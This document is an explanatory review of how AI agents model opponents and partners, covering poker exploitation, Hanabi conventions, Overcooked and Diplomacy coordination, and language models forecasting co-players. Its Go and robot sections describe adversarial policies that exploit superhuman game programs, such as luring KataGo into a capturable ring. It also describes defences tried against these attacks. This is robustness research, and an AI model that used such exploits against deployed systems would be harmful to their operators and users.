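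Looking ahead also makes exploitability difficult to control. A program that starts a new search mid-game has to allow for what the opponent might have done earlier, and the usual methods assume that the program isn't deliberately weakening its own policy. In an example from the 2021 paper by Milec and colleagues, the agent's true payoff against a worst-case opponent was −3, but two standard methods calculated −3.5 and −2. The first error makes an agent too cautious, and the second lets it take more risk than intended. Their solution keeps the whole path from the start of the game in the calculation, which is feasible for poker but too slow for long games such as Stratego. In Leduc hold'em, this method could gain more than twice as much as the best equilibrium policy with almost no exploitability.

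Other search methods give up most of the profit to stay safe. In the Leduc tests, safe exploitation search, from *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, was hardly exploitable but gained only slightly more than the best equilibrium policy. It uses the model to work out which situations the opponent is likely to be in, but not to predict what the opponent will do next. Milec and colleagues (2025) say the method of Ge and colleagues has the same limitation. Ge and colleagues report that their method exploited opponents more and was less exploitable than earlier methods in their poker tests.

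### Does a planner need an accurate model?

Researchers often cannot calculate exploitability outside card games and small examples, so they may have to compare win rates instead. *Does it matter how well I know what you're thinking?* reports that, in a war game, a planner that evolves sequences of moves depended much more on an accurate opponent model than tree search did. The modelled opponents follow fixed rules, such as attacking only when they outnumber the defenders by a certain ratio.

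When the evolutionary planner modelled an opponent that attacks only at odds of ten to one, the model helped only if the real opponent's threshold was nine or ten. The researchers suspected that a wrong model hurts this planner more because it spends equal effort on all four actions in a plan, including later ones that depend on predictions further ahead. Shortening its plans to one action helped somewhat, but performance still dropped steeply when the model was wrong, so the suspected cause explains only part of the difference.

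They also ran two tournaments, one for each kind of planner. The table shows averages of some of the published win rates. The "fixed rule" is the rule followed by one of the six rule-based players.

| Planner | Assumes that the opponent | Wins against rule-based players | Wins against similar planners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary | never acts | 59% | 55% |
| Evolutionary | follows a fixed rule | 59% | 50% |
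| Tree search | never acts | 55% | 52% |
| Tree search | follows a fixed rule | 57% | 47% |
| Tree search | also uses tree search | 53% | 56% |

Tree-search planners that assumed a rule-based opponent did better against rule-based players and worse against other planners. Assuming the opponent also used tree search had the opposite effect. The tree-search assumption produced the best overall average in the tournament, but seven of the thirteen entrants used tree search, and a different mix of opponents could have changed the ranking. Each planner had only one or two milliseconds per decision, so the results may not hold for planners that can search further.

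### When the safe choice rules out cooperation

In zero-sum games, the policy that guarantees the most in the worst case is also an equilibrium policy. In other games, a self-interested co-player may have no reason to bring about the worst case, so preparing for it can needlessly reduce the agent's reward.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a player can guarantee itself at most −2 per round, by always defecting. Tit-for-tat can fall short of this by at most 1 point over the whole game, which happens when the co-player always defects, because tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round. A player that accepts no risk at all can't risk even this 1 point, so it gives up the −1 per round it could have earned with a co-player willing to reciprocate.

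Damer and Gini show a similar problem in a version of the traveller's dilemma. Two players each name a number from 1 to 10, and both receive the lower number. If the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets an extra 1 and the other loses 1. Naming 1 guarantees a payoff of at least 1, which is more than any other choice guarantees. But a player known to have committed to 10 will get at least 8 from a self-interested co-player, whose best replies are 9 and 10.

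Worst-case safety can also become meaningless. If a co-player has a punishing move that is equally bad for the agent whatever the agent does, every policy has the same worst case. A rule that permits any policy with a good enough worst case then permits all of them, including a best response that relies entirely on the prediction.

Damer and Gini's alternative, the restricted Stackelberg response with safety, distinguishes between a selfish co-player and a hostile one. It assumes that the co-player acts as predicted with probability w, and otherwise learns the agent's policy and does what is best for itself. The agent considers only policies whose worst-case payoff is at most r below the most it could guarantee, and chooses the one with the highest expected payoff under these assumptions.

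Their main example is a five-action version of rock-paper-scissors with small bonuses and penalties that the players share. A player can guarantee itself at most 0. If the co-player is predicted to choose rock, the best response earns 1.5 when the prediction is right but −0.5 against a selfish co-player who knows the agent's policy. A particular mixture of two actions earns 0.7 in both cases, if the co-player breaks a tie between its best replies in the agent's favour. When r is large enough to allow either policy, the agent should use the mixture as long as w is below 0.6. The mixture isn't safe in the strict sense, since a hostile co-player could hold it to −0.6.

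The agent can learn w by comparing how well the co-player's past moves fit the prediction with how well they fit a tendency to maximise its own payoff. It sets r using safe policy selection. In 100-round games of the five-action example, the agent took 10 to 20 rounds to recognise a selfish co-player, and from then on it earned more than the guaranteed payoff. Safe policy selection alone treated the same co-player as hostile and earned only the guaranteed payoff. Against a truly hostile co-player, both methods fell back on the safe policy. Against a selfish co-player in the traveller's dilemma, a restricted Nash response quickly dropped to the lowest number and safe policy selection did so gradually, while the Stackelberg methods did well.

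These selfish and hostile co-players knew the agent's exact probabilities in every round, so the agent could easily commit to a policy and be believed. A real co-player would have to infer those probabilities from the agent's actions and might get them wrong. Damer and Gini also point out that their method treats a mildly hostile co-player as fully hostile and accepts the guaranteed payoff, when it might do better by offering that co-player a larger reward for cooperating.

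## When AI systems misjudge other AI systems

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, in which an agent trains against copies or past versions of itself. This training builds in an opponent model without anyone having to write one, because the agent learns what works best when everyone else acts as it does.

This assumption does no harm in a two-player zero-sum game if training reaches an equilibrium, since an equilibrium policy gets at least the value of the game against any opponent. In a cooperative game, it can do harm even when training succeeds completely. For example, cars are safe if they all keep left or all keep right, and self-play finds one of these solutions, but a car trained to keep left is dangerous among cars trained to keep right.

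### Agents that trained apart

The same problem arises when two different agents train together and each adapts to the other. Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, measured it in small grid worlds. They trained a pair of agents, repeated the whole run with different random seeds, and then compared pairs from the same run with pairs from different runs. If D is the average total score of pairs that trained together and O that of pairs that trained apart, the proportional loss is

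(D − O) / D

This effect is called joint policy correlation. In laser tag, an agent scores a point by hitting the other twice with a beam, which sends the other back to a starting position. In gathering, the agents collect apples, and in pathfinding, both agents score when both have reached their destinations.

| Game | Trained together | Trained apart | Loss | Loss after training against mixtures |
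|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tag, smallest map | 30.44 | 20.03 | 34.2% | 5.5% |
| Laser tag, middle map | 23.06 | 9.06 | 62.5% | 8.2% |
| Laser tag, largest map | 20.15 | 5.71 | 71.7% | 15.0% |
| Gathering | 147.34 | 146.89 | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Pathfinding | 108.73 | 106.32 | 2.2% | none |

(The published averages for the middle map actually imply losses of about 61% and 13%, so that row contains an error somewhere.)

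The scores add up both agents' points, so the loss in laser tag means that agents trained apart tagged each other less often in total, not that one agent beat the other. Perhaps each had learned where its own training partner tended to be. The loss grew with the size of the map, as the agents could see less of it at once. Lanctot and colleagues attribute the tiny losses in gathering and pathfinding to how little coordination those tasks need.

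The last column shows their remedy, policy-space response oracles. It starts with a random policy for each player, then repeatedly trains a new policy to do well against a mixture of the co-player's earlier policies, adds it to the pool and recalculates the mixture from how the policies score against each other. Fictitious play is the special case that weights all earlier policies equally, while ordinary independent learning puts all the weight on the co-player's current policy. The experiments used a faster, parallel version with ten levels of policies. On the largest map, most of the benefit came early, with the loss falling to 24.6% after three levels and 15.6% after five. But agents trained this way sometimes did worse with the partners they had trained with. In pathfinding, these pairs averaged 90 points instead of 109.

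### Private conventions in Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players can see their partners' cards but not their own. The team builds five stacks, one for each colour, by playing cards in order, and can score up to 25 points. Three wrong plays end the game. Players have a limited supply of hints, each of which points out all of a partner's cards of one colour or one number. Experienced teams use conventions to infer more from a hint than its literal meaning.

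In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained twelve agents with each of four methods and tested them in cross-play, where agents play with partners trained separately by the same method. The basic method was the strongest form of reinforcement learning for Hanabi at the time.

| Training method | With training partner | In cross-play |
|---|---|---|
| Basic self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
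| With other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| With card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| With both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

Agents that scored nearly perfectly with their training partners scored about a tenth as much with other partners. One agent hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard its first card, but the partner took the hint as an instruction to play its second card. Either convention works well when both players share it.

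The twelve agents differed in network architecture as well as random seed, so the score of 2.52 may be lower than it would have been if only the seeds had differed. An earlier self-play agent scored 20.99 with partners that differed from it only in seed, although Hu and colleagues had picked that agent for its cross-play score. How much the self-play assumption lowers scores therefore depends a lot on how similar the training runs are.

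Card prediction is an additional training task in which an agent predicts whether each of its cards is safe to play or discard. It helped slightly more than other-play alone, and Hu and colleagues think this is because it encourages agents to rely on what hints literally reveal.

### How other-play removes arbitrary conventions

Hu and colleagues explain other-play with a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers. Matching on any of nine levers earns 1 point, and matching on the tenth earns 0.9. An agent trained by self-play picks one of the nine, since two copies of it can easily agree on the same lever. Two agents trained separately this way will usually pick different levers, so they average only 1/9 of a point, or about 0.11.

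In other-play, an agent trains with a copy of itself that sees the game under different labels. A relabelling φ swaps states and actions in a way that leaves the game unchanged, such as exchanging two of the levers that pay 1. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return over random relabellings of its partner:

π* = arg max over π of E_φ [ J(π₁, φ(π₂)) ]

Here J is the players' shared return, and π₁ and π₂ are the parts of the policy that each player uses. Suppose the policy picks the 0.9 lever with probability p. Relabelling never changes which lever this is, but it randomly shuffles the other nine, so the expected return is

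0.9p² + (1 − p)²/9

This is about 0.11 at p = 0, dips slightly, then rises to 0.9 at p = 1, so other-play chooses the lever that self-play would never choose.

In Hanabi, players can swap the colours without changing the game, and *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) counts 120 such relabellings. During other-play training, each player sees its own random version of the colours. This makes a convention such as "blue means discard your first card" useless, because the partner may see the blue hint as red, but "a hint of any colour means play your fifth card" still works because it doesn't depend on which colour is which. Hu and colleagues found this second convention in one of their other-play agents, which was the worst partner in its group.

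"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination proves that if one agent's designer uses other-play, the other designer can do no better than to use it too. But choosing other-play still means assuming that the co-player uses it. If an other-play agent meets a self-play agent in the lever game, the other-play agent always chooses the 0.9 lever and the self-play agent never does, so they earn nothing. Two self-play agents would match one time in nine.

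Training with a more varied group of partners did not solve the problem in Hanabi. Hu and colleagues tried training agents as a population, and also tried two schemes in which agents respond to less sophisticated versions of each other, but none of these methods produced high cross-play scores. They note that the methods would also fail in the lever game. A population that trains together can still agree on an arbitrary lever.

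Other-play also needs someone to list the game's symmetries in advance. In *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025), agents instead discover relabellings themselves. The relabellings need only preserve the return of the best self-play policies, so more of them qualify than under the strict definition of a symmetry. Agents that independently discovered such relabellings learned policies that worked well in cross-play.

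### Opponents that win by playing badly

Zero-sum games have no conventions to share, so self-play can fail in them only if training stops short of an equilibrium. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Adversarial Policies* on simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play. They froze one robot, the victim, and trained a new opponent only to beat it, using less than 3% as many training steps as the victim had needed.

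In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. The normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial one won 86%. The adversarial blocker stayed on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

Gleave and colleagues then held the runner's observation of its opponent's position at a typical starting value, so the runner could not see what its opponent was doing. This blinded runner won 99% of its games against the adversary, which had therefore been winning through what the runner saw. As one would expect, the blinded runner did worse against the normal blocker, whose win rate rose from 47% to 78%.

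The adversary succeeded because it was trained to find behaviour that the victim handled badly. Strange behaviour alone was not enough. Opponents that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of the time in this game and in sumo wrestling, although they won 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts.

Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. But Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary that beat the improved runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. The new adversary lay on the ground and tripped the runner, so the defence may have stopped attacks that work purely by confusing the victim.

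### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

These robots were not especially good at their games, and a much stronger program might not have had the same weaknesses. So in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, players take turns placing stones and capture a group by surrounding it. KataGo combines a neural network trained by self-play with a tree search, and its strength depends on how many positions it searches per move.

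KataGo's search predicts the opponent's moves using KataGo's own network. An attacker that used its own network this way would mispredict an opponent that plays very differently, so Wang and colleagues' attacker used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves.

An attacker's success could depend heavily on how accurately it models its opponent. One attack on the Go program KataGo tricked it into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under computer scoring rules. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, the attacker won 88% of games if it simulated that search in full and 15% if it assumed KataGo did not search at all.

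The researchers then blocked this trick with a simple rule about passing and trained a second attacker. It lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, which it then surrounded and captured. For this attack, the cheaper and less accurate model of KataGo worked just as well, at least when KataGo searched up to 128 positions per move. The attack also worked without the rule about passing:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
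|---|---|
| No search | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

The last two rows are based on 50 games each. KataGo is already much stronger than any human when it searches 4,096 positions per move, while the attacker lost to human amateurs. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computing power as training KataGo.

Two other superhuman programs shared the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, even though it modelled both as if they played like KataGo. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the strategy from the game records and used it to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

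### Defences and new attacks

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which the ring attack was under way. The resulting networks soon learned to defend against the original attacker, and one of them beat it in all 50 games they played. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two others. One alternated between training an attacker and training the victim for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer to find out whether the architecture caused the vulnerability.

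| Defence | Attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, May 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 | larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
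| Nine rounds of training | new attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing.

The defences made KataGo harder to beat. According to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI, the win rate of the December 2023 ring attack fell to 27% when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. The new attacker that beat the nine-round defence needed less than 5% of the computing power used to train its victim, but it won only 4% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

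Over the nine rounds, the defenders used about one-eighteenth as much computing power as the attackers, and each victim ended up winning over 95% of games against the attacker it had trained on. But training against one attack gave poor protection against variants that a human would have found no harder to handle.

All these Go programs date from 2024 or earlier. More recent evidence comes from a card game, Legends of Code and Magic. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports that agents closely matched against each other scored 28 points apart against an opponent trained to beat them. This result is based on only one training run per defence, but it fits the pattern in Go, where playing well against ordinary opponents is a poor predictor of worst-case performance.

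### A false assumption or a misread position?

One explanation for KataGo's defeats is that self-play prepared it for the wrong opponent. It had trained only against versions of itself, and those games rarely included attempts to build a ring of stones and capture it. Another explanation is that KataGo misjudged the positions. Go has no hidden information, so whether a position is lost with best play does not depend on the opponent.

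KataGo's forecasts support the second explanation. For most of the game, it typically put its chance of winning above 99%, and this estimate then fell suddenly, often just one move before it lost the ring. However, KataGo's network learns to predict the results of games against itself. If a copy of KataGo would also have missed the capture, a 99% forecast could have been right for self-play and wrong only for the actual opponent.

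In the first defence, KataGo learned to stop the original attack by playing against itself from positions where a ring was already forming. It had lacked experience of those positions, but it did not need a new kind of opponent to learn from them, so its copies must have been able to punish the mistake at least some of the time.

Training directly against the attackers did not solve the problem either. In the nine-round defence, 18% of the victim's training games were against an attacker, but it still lost to new versions of the ring. This suggests that the network learned to recognise particular shapes but not the general rule about rings, which human amateurs pick up easily. Wang and colleagues also found that two positions differing by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without, produced sharply different activity in a few parts of one layer of the network.

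The immediate cause therefore seems to be an error in evaluating positions, and self-play probably explains why KataGo's training never corrected it. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play the likely remaining cause of the weakness, having ruled out convolutional networks. Testing this properly would require training an equally strong Go program by another method, such as against a varied population, and attacking it in the same way. A commenter on the *Beyond the Board* post on the Alignment Forum suggests that some of the newer attacks may work by delaying the loss until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect, which would also be an evaluation error.

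In Hanabi, by contrast, the agents judged their situation correctly for the partner they had trained with, and almost all of the loss came from pairing them with other partners.

### Language models against adaptive programs

Language models usually have not trained with their co-players, so they have to predict what a co-player will do from the history of play. Xie and colleagues tested this with 50-round matches of hide-and-seek, where each round is worth +1 or −1. Some opponents followed simple rules, such as win-stay/lose-shift, which repeats the last action after a win and changes it after a loss. Others were learners at three levels of sophistication, the simplest of which learned only how often the language model chose each action.

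Larger models did not do better against the most sophisticated of these opponents. The 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost 4.9 points per match as seeker and 11.1 as hider, while the 72-billion-parameter version lost 13.0 and 16.1. Reasoning for longer before acting did not consistently help either.

Training helped against familiar opponents but carried over unevenly to another language model. After fine-tuning on good moves, Qwen2.5-7B averaged +2.3 as seeker against the most sophisticated learner, up from −13.5, and −1.2 as hider, up from −14.4. Against GPT-5.4, a much stronger language model from OpenAI, it scored +1.9 as seeker but −14.7 as hider. A model trained by reinforcement learning scored over 33 points per match in both roles against win-stay/lose-shift, but −8.6 and −17.5 against GPT-5.4. These losses resemble those of the laser-tag agents that trained apart, though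 GPT-5.4 may simply be a better player.

### Telling a model about its co-player

Xie and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B directly to predict the opponent's odds. The prompts included the opponent's type and settings but not its current beliefs. With this information, the mean squared error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Always answering one half would give an error of 0.059. In new matches, the error was 0.012 with the information and 0.052 without it.

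The model had learned to make predictions about an opponent when given information about it, but not to recognise the opponent from its behaviour. A model that always had this information in training had an error of 0.049 when tested without it. Leaving the information out of half of the training examples reduced that error to 0.034. Even then, forecasts improved only for the two more sophisticated types of learner and got worse for the simplest one.

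GPT-5.4 showed a similar gap without any such training. When given the exact rules an opponent used to update its beliefs, it calculated the opponent's odds almost perfectly in 52 of 54 decisions. When it had to infer the opponent's beliefs from the history alone, its reports had an error of 0.027, worse than the 0.013 it would have got by always answering one half.

In another test, they replaced GPT-5.4's own estimate of what the opponent expected with the correct value. Its forecast error fell from 0.043 to 0.015, and its choices matched the best response in 52 of 54 decisions instead of 36. This large improvement may not require much reasoning about the opponent. A seeker that expects heads will choose heads, and a hider that expects heads will choose tails, so the best reply to either is tails. A player could therefore do very well by always choosing the opposite of what the opponent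 expects.

Knowing more about a co-player does not always improve the outcome. In the prisoner's dilemma experiments by Weis and colleagues, agents that knew who they were playing ended up defecting against each other. In hide-and-seek, one player's gain is the other's loss, so there was no cooperation for this knowledge to disrupt.

### Wrong forecasts, unused forecasts and changed co-players

A language model can do badly because it wrongly predicts what its co-player will do, because it fails to act on a correct prediction, or because the co-player has changed since the model formed its view. The final score may not show which of these happened.

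GPT-5.4's mistakes seem to come mostly from wrong forecasts, because it nearly always chose well when given the right beliefs. One of Xie and colleagues' versions of Qwen2.5-7B is an even clearer case. Its stated forecasts agreed with its other answers, such as its final action, over 99% of the time, but the forecasts were worse than always answering one half.

Sobotka and colleagues provide the best evidence that language models make forecasts they don't use. Their probes read odds from the network, and the best response to those odds would usually have earned more than the model's own play. *Position* (2024) uses a more direct method that needs no access to the network. It first asks a language model to predict the other player's next choice, then gives the prediction back and asks what to do. An experimenter can then check whether the model's choice is a best response to its prediction,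 even if the prediction is wrong.

It is unclear whether the second problem persists in current models. Sobotka and colleagues' largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, is from 2024, as are Qwen2.5 and Mistral Large 2, one of the models in *Position*. GPT-5.4 is much newer, although OpenAI has since released stronger models. However, the test with correct beliefs did not examine whether GPT-5.4 acts on its own forecasts. Asking it to state a prediction and a best response before acting raised its score by 9.0 points per match as hider, but the gain of 1.7 as seeker was too small to distinguish from chance. This may mean that it had not been making full use of what it could predict, or that writing the steps down improved the prediction.

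Co-players that change are the least studied of the three. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* (2025) entered language models in a repeated prisoner's dilemma tournament against 240 classical strategies, where they did at least as well as the best of these. But they adapted less well than people when the conditions of the interaction changed. A model can do well in a tournament despite this weakness, because a strategy such as tit-for-tat reacts to its co-player without ever changing its rule.

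Xie and colleagues' learners change during a match, but most of the forecasting tests used recorded games, where a prediction cannot affect what the opponent does next. The researchers have not yet tested in live play whether the models with better forecasts also earn more. An opponent that notices it has become predictable may change its behaviour, as the Go attackers did when they found new versions of the ring after KataGo had learned to stop the old one.

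## When AI systems misjudge people

An agent that learned by self-play has never played with a person, so it expects people to act as its training partners did. Programs with this limitation have still beaten human experts at Go and other competitive games. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) explains that cooperation is different because a partner's mistakes hurt the agent, especially if it didn't allow for them, while an opponent's mistakes help it. In one of the paper's examples, an agent picks a move because it guarantees at least 3 points, and gets 7 when its opponent replies badly. In the cooperative version, the agent picks a move that would earn 8 points if its partner continued well, but the partner makes a mistake and they get 1, the worst possible result.

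### Cooking with people

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps, put the soup in a dish and deliver it. Both earn 20 points for each soup. The researchers designed most of their five kitchens to cause particular problems. In Coordination Ring, the cooks walk around a central counter and block each other unless they go in the same direction.

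The researchers recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen and split them in half. On each half they trained a model of human play by behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to predict what a person would do in each situation. One agent then learned to cook alongside the first model, while others learned by self-play or in a small population of agents. The second model stood in for a person in tests.

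The self-play agents scored very well with copies of themselves and far worse with the human stand-in. With the stand-in, they struggled even to match the first imitation, which had learned only to copy people. The agent trained with that imitation did much better. The stand-in's clumsiness doesn't fully explain the self-play agents' low scores, because an agent trained directly with the stand-in scored higher still.

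Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitation scored higher than both alternatives in three kitchens and about as well as the better of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant, but smaller than in simulation. The researchers had excluded games in which participants spent their time obstructing the agent or just watching it. With those games included, the advantage over self-play fell just short of significance (p = 0.06).

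Carroll and colleagues suspect that the gap narrowed because people adapt and the stand-in could not. In a kitchen called Cramped Room, self-play agents kept carrying soup along one route even when a person was standing in the way. People worked this out and moved. The agent trained with the imitation gained less from people's flexibility because it needed less of it. It also could not have learned to use that flexibility, since its training partner never adapted.

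A separate experiment used planning instead of learning. One planner worked out the best joint plan for both cooks, took its own first step, and planned again after seeing what its partner did. It did badly with the human stand-in, largely because it planned for a partner who moves optimally, and human play is much slower. Giving a planner the stand-in's exact policy solved the problem. A planner given the other imitation, made by the same method from different games, could do much worse because the two cooks got stuck in loops for the rest of the game. The researchers had removed all randomness from the imitations to make planning feasible, and a real person would presumably have broken the loop. Still, the result shows that a planner's performance can depend on details of a human model that nobody has checked.

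Agents that imitate people, known as clones, also have limits as test partners. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how clones and real people divided the cooking and delivering in three of these kitchens. The clones did not cover the full range of human behaviour, so a ranking of agents tested with clones may not hold when those agents play with people.

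### Partners of every skill level

The advantage of training with a human imitation may have come from learning how people behave, or simply from the imitation being erratic enough to make the agent robust. Carroll and colleagues thought the second explanation unlikely but could not rule it out.

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, tested a method they named fictitious co-play, which uses no human play. They trained 32 self-play agents that differed only in their random starting point. They saved each one at the beginning, middle and end of training, which gave them a pool of beginners, average players and experts with various habits. They then trained a new agent to do well with the whole pool. The pool's members never changed, so the new agent had to adapt to them.

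The weaker partners turned out to be essential. The table shows how many soups the pair delivered per game with test partners that the agent had not met:

| Test partner | Trained with all skill levels | Trained with experts only |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of a person | 10.6 | 4.7 |
| Varied self-play agents | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| Untrained agent | 8.6 | 1.0 |

An agent trained only with experts can barely work with a beginner. Once the pool of training partners included all skill levels, varying their network design as well brought no further benefit. Increasing the pool from 4 partners to 32 raised deliveries with the imitation from 8.4 to 10.6, and increasing it to 128 added almost nothing.

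The method also worked with people. In one study, 114 participants each played 20 one-minute games with different agents. Teams with the fictitious co-play agent delivered more soups than teams with any other agent (p < 0.001 in every comparison), including an agent trained with an imitation of human play. But participants preferred the fictitious co-play agent to that one by only a small margin (p = 0.047). The fictitious co-play agent also used a kitchen's two pots about equally, as people do, while the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

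This shows that an agent can learn to work with people in Overcooked without human data. It doesn't show that human data are useless, because the comparison changed two things. The human imitation played more like a person than the self-play partners did, but there was only one imitation, made from half of five recorded games per kitchen. Strouse and colleagues suggest combining the approaches, and mention earlier work in which training with several human imitations made agents more robust when paired with unfamiliar artificial partners.

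### Unfamiliar kitchens

All these agents trained in the kitchen where they would later be tested. Carroll and colleagues had wondered whether an agent that had to cook in any kitchen would learn more general ways of coordinating, which might also work with people. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) tried this with ordinary self-play. Their agent always trained with a copy of itself, but the kitchen kept changing, generated by a program that could produce about 10¹⁷ different ones.

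Eighty people played with the resulting agents in two difficult kitchens that the agents had never seen. These teams scored higher than teams with a fictitious co-play agent that had trained in those kitchens, but lower than teams with E3T, a method that makes the training partner partly random and has the agent predict its partner's actions. Participants still rated the agent trained across many kitchens as the most adaptive and least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues point out that adapting can lower the score when the person has chosen a poor strategy.

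Agents trained across many kitchens can still keep some private habits. In a simpler task where two agents must meet at one of two goals, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, found that agents trained this way coped with new goal locations but did worse with new partners. To vary partners as well as kitchens, their own method trains a small pool of partners across many kitchens, saves them at three skill levels, and then trains a new agent with the pool, again across many kitchens. The new agent also has to predict the next state of the game. Predicting this well requires anticipating its partner, since the next state depends on both cooks' actions. Without the prediction task, scores with unfamiliar agents dropped clearly.

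The agent learned to tell skilled partners from unskilled ones and to act differently with each. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the agent is carrying an onion, and the nearer pot contains one onion while the other contains two. With a well-trained partner, the agent usually uses the nearer pot and leaves the partner to add the last onion. With a poorly trained partner, it more often walks to the other pot and completes a soup itself.

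In tests with 73 people, this agent had the highest average score of six methods in two kitchens it had not trained in, and participants rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others. The comparison left out E3T, which had outscored the many-kitchens agent in the earlier study, so it does not show which method scores best with people. It is also unclear whether a more varied pool of partners made the difference, because this pool scored 0.30 on a measure of how differently its members act in the same situation, while the pool of a rival method designed for variety scored 0.43. The agent's estimate of skill matched participants' own reports of their experience only loosely, and Zhang and colleagues say the estimate reflects general ability, not what a particular partner intends to do.

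### Human conventions in Diplomacy

In Overcooked, an agent that meets enough different partners will probably meet some that resemble people. That is much harder in a game with a vast number of possible conventions, such as Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. Players write their orders at the same time, and a unit can support another player's attack or defence, so players do well by cooperating with some rivals against others. In the "no-press" version, they cannot talk and have to signal their intentions through moves. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible actions in a turn.

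Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained an agent called DORA by self-play, without any human games. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy. In the full game, one agent based on human data did extremely badly among six copies of DORA, but DORA underperformed among six agents based on human data. Each way of playing worked better when most of the other players shared it, which suggests that the game has several equilibria and that self-play had found one that people do not use.

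This experiment used programs trained on human games in place of people. It also compared DORA's play with several features of human play at once, so it can't show which of DORA's habits caused the trouble.

Starting from a human-like policy and then improving it by self-play helps, but the policy still drifts away from human conventions. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, kept it close by changing what the players in the agent's search try to maximise:

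u_i(π_i, π_others) − λ D(π_i‖τ_i)

Here u_i is player i's expected score, τ_i is a policy that imitates people, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which grows as π_i departs from τ_i. The number λ sets the price of departing. If Q(a) is the expected score from action a, with the other players' behaviour held fixed, the best policy under this rule is

π(a) ∝ τ(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ)

This has the same form as the rule Weis and colleagues used in the prisoner's dilemma, with 1/λ in place of their β, but it starts from a model of people instead of the agent's own past play.

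Suppose people choose move A 80% of the time and move B 20% of the time, and B is worth 0.1 more on a scale where winning the whole game is worth 1. The probability of playing B then depends on λ as follows:

| λ | Probability of B |
|---|---|
| very large | 20% |
| 1 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 65% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% |

The player copies people, including their mistakes, when λ is high. With a low λ, it switches to almost any better move, but it still never plays one to which the imitation model gives zero probability. At any λ, it chooses among equally valuable moves in the same proportions as people do, which favours existing conventions over new ones that work no better.

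The same formula also improves predictions of other players. A model trained only to imitate human play tends to be weaker than the people it imitates, and earlier work had found that search with this penalty predicts human moves at least as well as imitation while playing much better. Bakhtin and colleagues drew λ at random from a range during the search to represent players who differ in how closely they follow common practice. Their agent, Diplodocus, modelled every player with this range but chose its own moves with a low λ, so it predicted human-like play from others while playing closer to a best response itself.

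Two versions of Diplodocus played in a 200-game tournament with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Every game had one program and six people, all anonymous. The two versions had the highest average scores among the 48 participants who played more than two games, and they came first and third in a rating adjusted for opponents' strength. This is strong evidence that the system as a whole suited human opponents. The tournament didn't test Diplodocus in games where all the other players were self-play agents, and human conventions could be a handicap there.

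### Telling the mistakes apart

The planner that assumed perfect movement overestimated its partner's ability. DORA had trouble with conventions, since its moves made sense among players who followed the same ones. The agents trained with unchanging partners did not account for people learning during a game. All these mistakes lower the score, but an experimenter can tell them apart by changing one thing at a time.

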